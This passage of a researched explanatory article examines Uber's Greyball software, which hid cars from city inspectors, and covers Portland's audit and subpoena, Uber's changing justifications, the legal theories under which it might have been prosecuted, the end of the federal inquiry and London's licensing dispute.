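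PBOT found no evidence of Greyball after April 2015, but wrote that this did not prove definitively that Uber had stopped using it, because "It is inherently difficult to prove a negative." Another of its four findings was that Portland had a well-developed system for identifying attempts to evade regulators. That assessment was generous, since the bureau was reviewing its own inspections and had not discovered Greyball in 2014.

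### Complaints from riders

To answer Fish's question about customers, PBOT relied mainly on complaints. It looked for signs that many riders had had their rides canceled or that people in particular areas, especially poorer ones, routinely could not get a car. It found none and concluded that neither company had denied rides based on location.

There was little evidence for this. PBOT had recorded 246 complaints about all taxi and ride-hailing companies together, and it expected the market to provide close to 7 million rides in 2017 alone. A greyballed customer who saw an empty map would be especially unlikely to complain to PBOT, having no particular driver or ride to report. Customers who do complain may write to the company instead, and Hull Caballero and colleagues observed that the city would then probably never be involved.

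The 2016 audit also suggests that passengers report few refusals to the city. Ride-hailing companies reported failing to fulfill 2 percent of requests in July 2016, or 20,000 for every million requests. Between January and May of that year, PBOT logged about 30 complaints, six of which alleged that a driver had refused a passenger. Most unfulfilled requests surely have innocent causes, but if a company had hidden a few thousand deliberate refusals among them, the complaints would hardly have revealed it.

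Ride data would have been better suited to the question, because the companies had to report canceled rides and the ZIP codes where trips began. PBOT listed analysis of ride data among its methods, but its finding on location cites only inspections and complaints. Hull Caballero and colleagues had found that the bureau never verified the companies' ride data and had not studied it systematically since the summer of 2015, partly for lack of staff. Two years after the Greyball audit, the Portland City Auditor's *Transportation Bureau still has not analyzed service data* (2019) reported that the bureau had done no in-depth analysis of service levels or disparities since 2015. Portland could fairly say that it had seen no sign of discrimination by neighborhood, but it had done little of the analysis that might have revealed any.

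### What other regulators suspected

PBOT also sent a survey to 60 U.S. agencies that regulated ride-hailing companies, and 17 replied. They included regulators in Chicago, San Francisco, Seattle, Philadelphia and Austin, as well as the Nevada Taxicab Authority. Seven of the 17 had suspected that a ride-hailing company was using Greyball or similar software against them, and four said they had evidence.

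One agency felt, on anecdotal evidence, that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Others believed the app had blocked or deceived their inspectors or police. PBOT named the agencies that replied but did not say which agency gave which answer, so readers cannot link a suspicion to a city or check it against other reports from there.

The replies show that Portland's experience was probably not unique, but they are a poor guide to how common it was. The four agencies make up 24 percent of the 17 that replied and 7 percent of the 60 that PBOT approached. Agencies that had trouble with Uber may have been more willing to answer. The wording could also have influenced them, since PBOT first told them that Uber had used software "specifically designed to block regulators" and then asked whether they had suspected anything similar. By then they had probably read about Greyball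 in the news, which would have made an old canceled ride look more suspicious.

The answers are also biased in the other direction. Only eight of the 17 agencies carried out street inspections, and one of those had started that March. Seven collected data from the companies, but only two of those said they had any procedures for verifying it, and PBOT judged those procedures minimal at best. An agency that never orders a ride undercover has little chance of noticing that a company is refusing its officers, so a "no" from it is very weak evidence.

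### The subpoena and the end of the case

The case stayed open after the audit because the software and playbook were still missing. In March, Saltzman had expected to get what he needed without compelling Uber to provide it, but he now proposed a subpoena, as Fish had urged from the start. He said in Reuters' *Portland Plans to Subpoena Uber Over Controversial Software* (2017) that the city could eventually review Uber's permission to operate if the company refused to comply, but that the city was not ready to go that far. Uber's Oregon manager replied that the company had "fully cooperated".

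The council approved the subpoena unanimously on May 10. *Resolution No. 37284* lists what Uber had failed to provide: information about the software, the managers' playbook, and the policies for deciding which riders to block and how. The policies mattered most for Portland's inquiry because the city could have used them to examine whether Uber's criteria would also flag ordinary customers, which neither inspections nor complaints could show.

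The Portland Mercury (2017) reported that this was only the second time anyone could remember the council using its subpoena power. The first was about a decade earlier, in a dispute with an electric utility. Some officials admitted privately that they weren't sure what Portland would do with the Greyball software if the city got it. Mayor Wheeler asked whether the subpoena might interfere with the federal criminal investigation that had just become public, and a city attorney said he would probably check with the prosecutors.

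Saltzman closed the case on September 14, 2017. He said that Uber had complied with the subpoena and that the city now better understood how far Uber had used Greyball in Portland. He told the reporter Rachel Monahan that the city did not believe Uber was greyballing regulators or customers, and that Uber had adopted policies against it. Monahan's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* reports that he also said there was "no evidence of discrimination by economic status or zip code".

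Portland did not fine or otherwise penalize Uber, perhaps partly because the city did not expressly ban blocking officials until April 2015, after the evasion Uber had admitted. Uber said it was pleased with the closure, according to Fortune. The figures the press reported that week, 17 accounts and 29 refused requests, were those in the April audit.

Willamette Week and Reuters asked for the records that Uber had handed over. The city refused, citing a nondisclosure agreement with Uber, and the two news organizations appealed to the county's district attorney, Rod Underhill. On November 2, Underhill sided with the city and ruled that the records were trade secrets (Monahan, 2017, *District Attorney Rod Underhill Rules Uber's Greyball Technology and Playbook Are a Trade Secret*). He reasoned that a competitor could learn from them how Uber ran its operations. The public could read the audit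 that PBOT had written before the subpoena, but not the records behind the city's decision to close the case.

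## How Uber explained and defended Greyball

Uber has not published a full account of Greyball. It explained the tool in short statements over about five years and changed its explanation as more became public about the people Uber had tagged.

### What Uber said, and when

On March 3, 2017, the day the Times article appeared, Uber defended the program in an email to Reuters. It said it denied rides to "fraudulent users who are violating our terms of service", including people who meant to hurt drivers, competitors trying to disrupt the business, and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings' meant to entrap drivers" (Chatterjee, 2017, *Uber used secret tool to deceive authorities*). In Portland, 16 of the 17 tagged accounts belonged to officials, although Uber's wording made the targets sound like private enemies working with officials. A current employee told Reuters that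 Uber had looked for suspected undercover police and regulators, but had not used Greyball in the United States for more than a year.

Five days later, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, gave a much blander description in *An update on "greyballing"* (Sullivan, 2017). He called it a technology for hiding the standard view of the app from a particular rider and showing that rider another version. He wrote that Uber had used it to let employees test new features, to run marketing promotions, to prevent fraud, to protect drivers from physical harm and to deter riders who broke its terms. The list no longer included competitors or stings. Sullivan announced a review of past uses and said Uber was "expressly prohibiting its use to target action by local regulators going forward", but that fully enforcing the ban would take some time.

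Uber had little reason to prohibit something it had never done, so the ban was a concession, although KQED noted that Sullivan did not acknowledge that targeting regulators had been company policy. The ban was also narrow. Sullivan kept the tool, which Monahan (2017) reported as an admission in *Uber Admits Its "Greyball" Software is Still Being Used*. He also mentioned local regulators but not the police. Two weeks later Uber's London company gave its own regulator a promise that covered law enforcement too. Sullivan blamed the delay on the way Uber's systems were configured, without saying more. Perhaps managers in many countries could apply tags, and Uber had to find the existing ones and block new ones.

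Portland asked whether Uber had used the software to detect officials "or any other persons seeking to use the Uber application" whom it wanted to screen out, Templeton reported. Uber's lawyers replied on April 21 that it had used the technology "exceedingly sparingly" there before the city approved its service in 2015, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News. They also disputed the Times's description of the software and wrote that Uber used the term and the technology "in a host of ways" that did not raise the city's concerns, as ITPro's *Uber faces criminal investigation over 'Greyball' tool* (2017) reports. Those ways included marketing and driver safety. The lawyers said that after 2014 Uber had not used the tool to exclude anyone in Portland from a ride, but the company said only that it had not used it "with respect to regulators in Portland" in background information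 for reporters, according to Willamette Week.

Whether 17 accounts is "sparing" depends on the comparison. Those accounts were a tiny fraction of Uber's riders, but Portland had sent out only three people on the first evening, so 16 officials may have been nearly everyone Uber had managed to spot. The lawyers disputed the Times's reporting, but they admitted in the same letter that Uber had tagged accounts and refused rides.

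A week later Bryce Bennett, Uber's general manager in Portland, said in a statement that the company had been "forthcoming" and accused Commissioner Nick Fish of making "baseless claims", according to KGW's *Portland concludes Uber 'Greyball' audit; no punishment issued* (2017). But the Portland Bureau of Transportation wrote in the audit that it viewed Uber's failure to comply fully "with deep concern".

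That September, after London refused to renew Uber's license, company officials said that any use of Greyball in Britain had been for legitimate reasons, according to Business Insider's *Uber exec says it never used its notorious 'Greyball' tech to evade*. Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, then head of Uber's European operations, also mentioned Greyball in an email defending the company to its employees. He was the manager who had written in 2014 that greyballing users was better than banning them.

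Uber's language changed again in 2018, when it was trying to win the license back. In *First witness statement of F Jones*, sworn for the appeal, Jones (2018) counted "the misuse of 'greyball' technology to evade regulatory and law enforcement" among the most significant of Uber's global problems. Jones conceded a good deal by calling this "misuse", but the word also suggests that employees strayed from the tool's proper purpose. It sounds more like a policy in the account of the Times's sources, who said that Uber's legal team had approved the tool and that its engineers had sent managers a playbook.

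In April 2018 Uber apologized to Portland's elected leaders. Chouza (2018), in *Turning a page in Portland*, acknowledged "certain missteps" and a failure to collaborate and be transparent, but did not mention Greyball. After the Uber Files came out in 2022, the company declined to defend its past behavior, and its spokeswoman Jill Hazelbaker told ICIJ that 90 percent of its employees had joined under the new chief executive.

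### Violence, competitors and fraud

Drivers did face violence in some countries, and protecting them is Uber's most sympathetic defense of Greyball. A false map may well protect a driver better than a ban, since an attacker, like an inspector, may not realize that Uber has blocked him. Occasionally the threat was said to come from the police. Elvidge (2018), in *First witness statement of T Elvidge*, mentions a 2015 report that officers outside Britain had twisted a driver's arm to make him open the app. But Uber could have helped that driver complain or sue. His treatment does not justify hiding cars from a permit inspector in Oregon, and no account of the Portland stings describes a threat to a driver.

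Some critics doubt that Uber cared much about violence. The Associated Press' *Uber lobbied politicians, used stealth tech to block scrutiny around the world* quotes a text in which Kalanick told colleagues that "Violence guarantee(s) success". His spokeswoman replied that he had never suggested taking advantage of violence at the expense of drivers' safety. The text is ugly, but it has little bearing on Greyball, because Kalanick could have seen a use for violence while other people at Uber were trying to keep drivers away from it.

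Uber had good reason to believe that competitors would abuse its app, because its own staff abused Lyft's. In *Uber's About-Face*, Steinhorn (2026) recalls joining Uber in 2014 and being assigned, along with colleagues, a burner phone with a fake name. They were to order Lyfts, learn how Lyft paid its drivers and eventually recruit them. Uber was therefore poorly placed to call customers who did the same fraudulent. The threat from competitors was also a reason to hide cars from them, but not from inspectors.

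Fraud ordinarily means something like riding on a stolen card, and a false screen may work better than a ban there too. Inspectors could look like fraudsters if they opened dozens of accounts on cheap phones. But an inspector meant to pay for the ride, and a card from a police credit union, one of the signals Uber used, suggests, if anything, that the customer is genuine. Portland's officers apparently used their real names, and they concealed only why they wanted the car.

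### Whether terms of service can exclude an inspector

Uber's broadest defense was its terms of service, which every rider accepted. A private business can generally turn away a customer for any reason the law does not forbid, and Portland did not expressly forbid blocking officials until April 2015. Before then, Uber could argue that it had no obligation to an inspector. The city might have answered that Uber was a common carrier, a business that offers transport to the public and must ordinarily take anyone who can pay, but Uber maintained that it only matched riders with drivers.

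Uber did not say in its first statement or in Sullivan's post which term an inspector broke by ordering a ride. American courts will not enforce a promise if the public interest harmed by enforcing it outweighs the interest in holding people to their word. The Supreme Court stated that test in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), though it upheld the agreement in that case. Even if a term did bar inspectors, it would probably do badly under the test, because its main effect would be to conceal violations of the law.

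American courts don't usually object to an officer posing as a customer, either. In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), a federal agent lied about who he was, was invited into a man's home and bought marijuana there. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that an agent may accept an invitation to do business just as a private person may. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), it held that a plainclothes detective who browsed and bought magazines in a shop open to the public had not carried out a search. An app that anyone with a phone and a credit card can use closely resembles that shop. But neither case involved a customer who had clicked to accept written terms, and no court appears to have decided whether Uber's terms could keep an inspector out.

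Businesses do have rights against inspectors. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that hotels must be able to contest a police demand for their guest registers before a neutral decision-maker. But a hotel that uses this right refuses openly, and the police can then argue their case. When Uber showed an officer an empty map, the city did not know that Uber had refused, so it could not contest the refusal.

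### Why ordering a ride is not entrapment

The legal defense of entrapment is much narrower than the everyday meaning, which may cover any trap set by the police. The Supreme Court set out its two elements for federal criminal cases in *Mathews v. United States* (1988): the government induced the crime, and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. In the classic example, *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met a man being treated for drug addiction, said that he was suffering too, and repeatedly asked him for drugs until he gave in. The Court threw out the conviction.

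Oregon has a similar rule by statute, which requires more than giving someone an opportunity to commit an offense. The statute also covers inducement by private people who cooperate with officials, so Uber's complaint about colluding "opponents" would not have failed just because they were private people, but it would have been difficult to show any inducement.

In Portland in December 2014, an UberX driver with the app switched on was waiting for a request from anyone nearby. An officer who ordered a ride pressed the same button as every other rider, offered no extra money and made no plea. If he had not ordered the car, the driver would have taken somebody else. An English court considered very similar facts in *Nottingham City Council v Amin* (2000), in which plainclothes officers flagged down a taxi in a district where the driver was not licensed to work. The court held that the evidence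 was admissible because the officers had only given the driver a chance that he freely took and would have taken from anyone.

The entrapment argument would have been stronger if an officer had begged an off-duty driver for a ride to the hospital, but nobody has described a Portland sting like that. If anyone induced the drivers to carry passengers without permits, it was Uber, which recruited them and promised to stand behind them if they were fined. Inducement by a private company acting on its own is not entrapment. Besides, entrapment is a defense raised after a charge, so even a driver with a good entrapment defense would have had to take it to court.

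### Taxi interests and outdated laws

Uber's talk of secret stings also reflected a belief that inspectors were acting for the taxi industry. Steinhorn remembers a "deep hatred for the taxi industry" that seemed to unite almost everyone at Uber. The belief had some basis, since taxi companies did press governments to act, and Elvidge described constant campaigning against Uber's business model. But it also misled Uber. In 2016 its London company suggested that rivals were behind its regulator's questions about how it accepted bookings. According to Transport for London, Elvidge later accepted that this accusation was unfair. Even when taxi owners did prompt an inspection, their involvement had no bearing on whether the driver had a permit.

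The claim that the law was outdated is stronger. Portland legalized the service within five months of Uber's launch, and by 2017 Bennett could point to more than 6,000 active drivers and 325,000 riders in the area. Those numbers are a good argument for changing the rules, but a weaker one for misleading the people who had to enforce the old ones. The unclear state of the law in some cities is a weaker argument still. If Uber honestly thought that a rule did not apply to it, it could have contested a ticket in court. Hiding its cars made it harder for a city to collect the evidence for such a case.

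### How a tool with proper uses can still be misused

Sullivan and the lawyers were right that the same technology can serve harmless purposes. Showing employees a new button before the public sees it also means giving them a different version of the app, and it harms nobody. But Uber cannot use that harmless example to justify tagging inspectors.

The false map worked the same way on attackers and inspectors, so the important question is why Uber tagged each account. To judge a tag, an outsider would need to know whose account it was on, who approved it, how long it stayed, and what evidence Uber had against that person, such as a driver's report of an assault. It also matters whether Uber told the person that it had refused service. Telling a violent rider might put a driver in danger, but Uber would have lost only its secrecy by telling a city inspector.

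A list of general purposes like Sullivan's contains none of this. Uber could produce better evidence when it had to. In November 2017 its London company gave the regulator a breakdown of all the tags that investigators had found in the United Kingdom. According to Elvidge, the investigators considered none of them illegitimate. A regulator that had the reason for each tag could check such a conclusion for itself.

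### What became of the review

Uber's parent company chose Jenner & Block, an American law firm, to investigate. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from London, where Transport for London kept asking Uber about the investigation. In May 2017 it asked who was investigating, and Uber London's reply did not name the firm. Elvidge later conceded that it would have been simple to include the name.

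The firm wrote to the regulator on June 30 that it had interviewed five people and found no evidence that Uber had used Greyball, or any other method, to impede enforcement in London. In August it added that some senior people in the London business had been party to messages about possible misuse abroad. It also said that Uber might have used the tool improperly in certain other countries, but that this was not confirmed. That is surprisingly vague for a review of how Uber had used the technology. Uber had counted its tags in Portland and would soon list those in Britain, so it could presumably have done the same elsewhere.

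Elvidge was one of the interviewees, but he never learned what the others had said. Transport for London asked whether there would be a report, but Uber does not appear to have published one. Uber was Jenner & Block's client, and outsiders cannot check the firm's conclusions, though its work may have been careful. A more independent arrangement was possible. That same summer, the accounting firm Deloitte had open access to Uber's booking system and examined it on the regulator's behalf. Deloitte's task was to find out when Uber accepted a booking, and did not include finding out whom Uber had tagged.

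No outside body appears to have confirmed publicly that Uber stopped greyballing officials everywhere. Portland's commissioner said he believed it had stopped there, but he relied partly on company records that the city did not release. By 2018 Transport for London no longer considered Greyball a concern, but it was deciding whether one company was fit to operate in London, where investigators had found no misuse. By 2017 the wider program ran mostly outside the United States, and for most of the countries involved, the public has only Uber's word that it stopped using Greyball on officials.

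## The Justice Department inquiry and whether Greyball was a crime

Federal prosecutors in San Francisco began looking into Greyball within two months of the Times article. They never said publicly which crime they suspected, and no charge has become public. Federal law seems to fit Greyball poorly, mainly because the inspectors Uber is known to have deceived worked for cities, not the federal government. State laws on hindering officials fit better but also have gaps.

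### How the inquiry became public

The Portland Bureau of Transportation gave the first official word of a federal inquiry into Uber in its audit of April 28, 2017. The bureau wrote that the U.S. attorney for Northern California, whose district includes Uber's headquarters, had notified the city of the inquiry. The city was cooperating with it. Bloomberg reported a federal investigation the same week but did not describe it as criminal.

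On May 4, Reuters reported that the Justice Department's inquiry was criminal, in a story published as Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017). A person familiar with the request said that a grand jury in Northern California had subpoenaed documents on how the tool worked and where Uber had used it. A second source confirmed that the investigation was criminal. It was in its early stages, and Reuters could not determine what the possible offense was. Uber's board had also hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to investigate. It is unclear how that firm's work related to the review by Jenner & Block that Uber described to London's regulator.

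Fox Business' *Uber Faces Federal Criminal Probe Over 'Greyball' Software* gave much the same account of the subpoena, also citing an unnamed person. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so the second report only slightly corroborates the first.

Better evidence came from Philadelphia, where a spokesman for the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing there, confirmed on the record that the Justice Department had asked it about software that helped Uber evade inspectors. This showed that prosecutors were looking beyond Portland. Krisher (2017), in *Feds probe Uber's use of fake app to stymie city inspectors*, also described a legal settlement between Uber and the Philadelphia authorities from December 2016, three months before the Times article. By then the authorities had worked out that Uber was blocking their inspectors. The settlement required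 Uber to reinstate accounts linked to card and telephone numbers that the authority believed Uber had blocked because of "enforcement activities". Krisher took this as a reference to Greyball, which is plausible, though the words would also fit an ordinary ban.

### What a grand jury subpoena means

A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who hear evidence in secret and decide whether there is probable cause to charge someone. It can also issue subpoenas ordering people to produce documents. In practice, prosecutors draft these subpoenas, and they need neither a judge's approval nor probable cause. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a company objecting to such a subpoena as irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that the documents will help the investigation. A grand jury may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make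 sure that nobody has broken the law.

The subpoena therefore meant that prosecutors thought Greyball worth investigating as a possible crime, and it required Uber to hand over records or fight the order in court. It did not mean that prosecutors had found a crime or planned to charge Uber. Grand juries also subpoena witnesses and companies whose employees are under suspicion.

Grand jury secrecy binds jurors and prosecutors but generally not the people who receive subpoenas, which may be how reporters learned of the Greyball inquiry. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell when an inquiry has ended, since a grand jury that charges nobody normally publishes nothing, and prosecutors have no general duty to announce that they have dropped a case.

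### Slowing down for a police car

Before the inquiry became public, the Times had asked Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University who also wrote for the paper, whether Greyball was legal. Henning thought it might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or amount to obstruction of justice, depending on local law. He saw nothing wrong with drivers easing off the gas when they see a police car ahead, but said Greyball "goes far beyond avoiding a speed trap." He was troubled that Uber was thwarting the law systematically.

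Henning's comparison is a good one, and it can be taken further. A driver who slows down is obeying the law, at least while the officer is watching, and the officer still sees the road as it is. Uber's drivers kept working without permits when an inspector opened the app, and Uber showed the inspector a false map. Greyball also differed from warning others about a speed trap, because it did nothing to make anyone obey the law. In 2014 a federal judge in Missouri barred a city from punishing drivers who flashed their headlights to give such a warning, partly because flashing is a way of telling other drivers to slow down.

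Several legal scholars whom TIME magazine consulted were more hesitant to judge whether Greyball was legal, according to an extract posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. One of them, Elizabeth Joh of the University of California, Davis, called it a deliberate attempt to thwart law enforcement and "not just evade" it, but thought it could be troubling without being illegal. Thwarting an official is not a crime in itself, so prosecutors would have needed a statute that covered what Uber did.

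### Obstruction of justice

Federal obstruction laws fit Greyball poorly because they mostly protect federal proceedings and investigations, and a Portland permit inspection was neither. One statute makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct the administration of justice in a federal court. Another covers proceedings before a federal agency or Congress, and requires that the defendant knew of a pending proceeding and corruptly tried to impede it. A third punishes anyone who falsifies a record to impede a federal investigation.

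Congress passed a law against obstructing state and local enforcement, but it applies only to conspiracies that protect illegal gambling businesses and include a state or local official. This narrow scope suggests that Congress left it to the states to prosecute most obstruction of local officers.

Portland offers one possible way around this problem. Uber moved the city's lawsuit to federal court on December 9, 2014, and by its own account was greyballing the city's officers until December 19. For about ten days, then, Uber was refusing rides to people gathering evidence for the other side in a pending federal case about whether its service was lawful. Nobody has reported that prosecutors considered this theory.

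Obstruction would have been hard to prove. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Supreme Court threw out a judge's obstruction conviction for lying to FBI agents because prosecutors had not shown that the lies were likely to affect the grand jury's proceedings. Under that ruling, deceiving an investigator is not automatically obstruction of a court. Uber began greyballing Portland's officers before the lawsuit began, apparently to keep drivers from getting tickets. The city also had other proof that Uber was operating, including completed rides, and it used its officers' canceled bookings as evidence. A jury might well have doubted that Uber was trying to affect the lawsuit.

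The same prosecutors' office later won an obstruction conviction against Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for concealing the company's 2016 data breach, not for Greyball. The obstruction charge rested on a pending proceeding before a federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission, and the known Greyball cases involved no such proceeding. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). In June 2026 Sullivan was still asking the Supreme Court to review it, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

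### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The federal hacking law contains several offenses, two of which might apply to Greyball. The first is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or going beyond the access one was given, and obtaining information. The second is knowingly sending code or commands to a computer and intentionally damaging it without authorization. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data.

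Uber mostly used its own computers, where it kept the tags, and the card numbers and locations it checked came from people who signed up for and used the app. Reuters noted that the program may have gone further than the terms of service suggested, for example in how it used card details. But in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California distinguished misusing information one already holds from breaking in to get it. The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

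A prosecutor would have a better argument that Uber damaged the officer's phone, since the phone belonged to the officer or the city and Uber sent false information to it. But the officer had installed Uber's app and used it to request a map. The false cars appeared only inside that app, and nothing suggests that Uber altered the phone or its other data. If showing false cars counted as damage, many other misleading screens would be computer crimes too. The case would be much stronger if Uber had secretly read an officer's messages to find out where he worked, but none of the employees who described Greyball to reporters alleged that.

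The narrow reading also protected the inspectors. Uber said it was enforcing its terms of service, but the same appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the hacking law.

### Wire fraud

Wire fraud fits the deception better than the hacking law does. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate electronic communications. Greyball's map was false because it showed cars that didn't exist, it mattered to officers trying to order a ride, and Uber meant it to mislead them. The data very probably crossed state lines.

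A fraud case over Greyball would have difficulty showing that cities were deprived of property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court reversed the fraud convictions of a man accused of lying to get video poker licenses from Louisiana. It held that a license is not the state's property before the state issues it, and that the state's main interest in licensing was regulatory. By the same reasoning, a city that cannot inspect a driver has lost some of its power to regulate, which is not property.

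A prosecutor could have answered that Uber cheated cities out of fines. *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005) gives this argument some support, since the Court upheld the wire fraud convictions of people who smuggled liquor into Canada, because they had deprived Canada of taxes it was owed. But a smuggler owes the tax as soon as the liquor crosses the border, while Portland had no fine to collect until an officer documented a violation. Fines also exist mainly to make people obey the law, so the argument is again about regulation.

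Cities also lost the working time that officers spent waiting for rides that never came. The Supreme Court considered a similar loss in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), after New Jersey officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor. The officials lied about the reason and used public employees' time, but the Court unanimously threw out their convictions because the lost time was incidental to the scheme, not its object. Uber's aim was to avoid tickets and impounded cars, and the inspectors' lost time was at most a side effect.

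*Kelly* was decided three years after the subpoena, so prosecutors in 2017 could have been more hopeful about this charge than they could be now, although *Cleveland* was already a serious obstacle.

### Conspiracy

The managers' playbook would have made it easy to show that people at Uber had agreed to use Greyball. But the main federal conspiracy statute requires an agreement either to commit a federal offense or to defraud the United States, and some act to carry out that agreement. If Greyball broke no other federal law, agreeing to use it would not be the first kind of conspiracy.

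The second kind comes close to describing Greyball. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court said that defrauding the United States includes obstructing a lawful government function "by deceit, craft or trickery", even if the government loses no money or property. If Portland's inspectors had worked for a federal agency, prosecutors would have had a strong case.

They did not, and the Court has refused to extend the statute to other victims. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), it held that a private company did not count as the United States merely because it received federal money and supervision. A city transportation bureau with some federal funding would presumably not count either. The outcome for this offense therefore depends almost entirely on which government employed the person Uber tagged.

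### State laws on hindering officials

States can make it a crime to hinder their inspectors, but their laws often cover only certain methods. Oregon's law against obstructing governmental administration, for example, applies to a person who intentionally hinders a government function by intimidation, force, or physical or economic interference or obstacle.

Prosecutors would not have had much trouble showing intent. Fortune reported that Uber's lawyers told Portland the company had used Greyball because it was "deeply concerned that its driver-partners would be penalized financially". That is close to an admission that Uber meant to frustrate enforcement. It would have been harder to show that the statute covered Uber's method, because it does not mention deception. A prosecutor could have argued that a refused ride was an economic obstacle, since it kept officers from buying the service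 they needed to inspect. Uber would have replied that the legislature did not intend the law to cover declining a customer.

Oregon also has a crime of hindering prosecution, which includes hiding an offender from the authorities. It applies only when the offender has committed a felony, and driving passengers without a city permit was a much less serious offense.

Pennsylvania's statute comes closest to Henning's distinction. It punishes obstruction by force, physical interference or obstacle, or "any other unlawful act", but exempts people who merely avoid complying with the law without "affirmative interference" in government functions. Slowing down for a police car is plainly exempt. But Uber identified particular officials and fed them false information, which looks like affirmative interference. Prosecutors would still have had to show that it used one of the listed means. If deceiving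 an inspector broke no other law, they would have had to show that the false map was an obstacle, which is arguable but far from certain.

Local prosecutors also had little time to bring charges. Oregon generally allows two years to prosecute a misdemeanor. The last refused ride that Uber admitted to was in December 2014, so the deadline had probably passed by the time the Times revealed Greyball in March 2017. Even if the offense continued until Uber removed the tags on April 24, 2015, prosecutors had about seven weeks after the article appeared. Secrecy therefore also protected Uber from prosecution, because officials who did not know why their bookings failed had little reason to open a criminal case in time.

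None of this settles whether Greyball was a crime in other countries, where Uber was using it most by 2017. The taxi and hire-car drivers who sued in Australia alleged offenses under state law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg Businessweek for an article on Uber's kill switch that definitions of obstruction "vary widely by country". A foreign law that made it a crime just to deceive an inspector would avoid most of the problems American prosecutors faced.

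### What Uber told investors

The inquiry came up again two years later, when Uber had to disclose its legal risks before selling shares to the public. In its prospectus, first published in April 2019 and completed that May, Uber (2019) wrote that it was the subject of Justice Department "criminal inquiries and investigations" and gave its handling of the 2016 data breach as the example.

Greyball appears by name a few sentences later, in a list of matters under inquiry by "various government authorities". Uber described it there as "a tool to limit the vehicle views available to regulatory enforcement authorities", a mild description of software that showed fake cars on a map. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Uber mentioned investigations of software "allegedly designed to evade and deceive authorities", although it had already admitted using Greyball on officials in Portland.

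The prospectus therefore shows that some government inquiry into Greyball was still open in spring 2019, or at least that Uber still thought it had to warn investors about one, but not that the Justice Department was running it. Fox Business' *The Latest* (2019) also reported a criminal investigation of the data breach separately from "other inquiries" into the software.

The law firm Willkie noted from the same round of disclosures that the department was also investigating Uber over payments to police in Indonesia and possible improper payments in China, India and Malaysia. The department had sent Uber requests about these payments in May and August 2017, around the time of the Greyball subpoena. The plural "criminal inquiries" therefore can't be taken as a reference to Greyball.

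When Uber updated this warning to investors in early 2020, it still reported Justice Department criminal inquiries but no longer listed Greyball among them. The Greyball inquiry may have ended, or Uber's lawyers may have decided that it no longer posed enough risk to mention. Uber also removed an item about a rape victim's medical records, and did not explain either change.

### How the inquiry ended

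No charges against Uber or its employees over Greyball have become public, nor has any settlement with federal prosecutors or notice that they closed the case. On July 21, 2022, the office that had been investigating Greyball agreed not to prosecute Uber over a separate matter, the 2016 data breach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* includes a detailed statement of facts about the breach but does not mention Greyball.

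One clause of the agreement may still cover Greyball. The office promised not to prosecute Uber for any other conduct that its lawyers had already "discussed with or otherwise disclosed to" prosecutors, as long as the company kept its side of the agreement. Uber's lawyers had very likely discussed Greyball with the office, since its grand jury had subpoenaed the records. This is an inference, because there is no public list of what they discussed. The promise bound only the Northern California office and did not protect current or former employees.

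By then, prosecutors may have given up little by making the promise. They must bring charges for most federal crimes within five years, and more than five years had passed since March 2017, when Uber said it would stop using Greyball against regulators. Prosecutors can sometimes extend the deadline, for example while they wait for evidence from abroad or if the company agrees, but there is no public sign that they did so here.

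A prosecution now seems very unlikely, but that doesn't mean prosecutors cleared Uber. They may have concluded that Greyball was legal, or that it was illegal under laws they had no power to enforce. They may also have believed they had a case but considered it too weak to bring, or less important than the data breach. Prosecutors have not published their reasons, and no American court appears to have ruled on whether greyballing an inspector is a crime.

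## What the London license case revealed

Transport for London could act on Greyball without showing that it was a crime. It licenses the companies that take bookings for minicabs, the prebooked cars that compete with London's black taxis, and in September 2017 it decided that Uber was not fit to hold a license. Sworn evidence and internal emails about Greyball became public during Uber's appeal the next year, while nothing comparable became public from the American criminal inquiry.

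### The "fit and proper" test

The Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998 requires the regulator to license an applicant that is "fit and proper" and meets any other set requirements. The Act does not define the phrase, and the courts have read it broadly. In *R (RBNB) v Crown Court at Warrington* (2002), a case about a pub, Lord Bingham asked whether the manager would run the business competently, within the law and within the terms of the license. In *McCool v Rushcliffe Borough Council* (1998), about a minicab driver, he said a licensing authority could rely on any reason that a fair-minded person could properly think right, and could use credible hearsay but not gossip. A regulator could therefore consider Greyball without waiting for a charge or conviction.

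The applicant was Uber's London subsidiary, which had held a license since May 2012. When judging a company, a regulator may also consider the people who control it. In a 1982 case, three London casinos lost their licenses for breaking the gaming laws, and new owners then bought the companies and replaced the managers. The court held that the old misconduct was still relevant, as was the change of management. Uber London's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), a written outline of its appeal, accepted that the court could consider other Uber companies' conduct if it affected the London business.

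Greyball's use abroad could matter in London because managers who ran the London business might have taken part in it, and because the parent company might lead its London subsidiary to behave the same way.

### From a short license to a refusal

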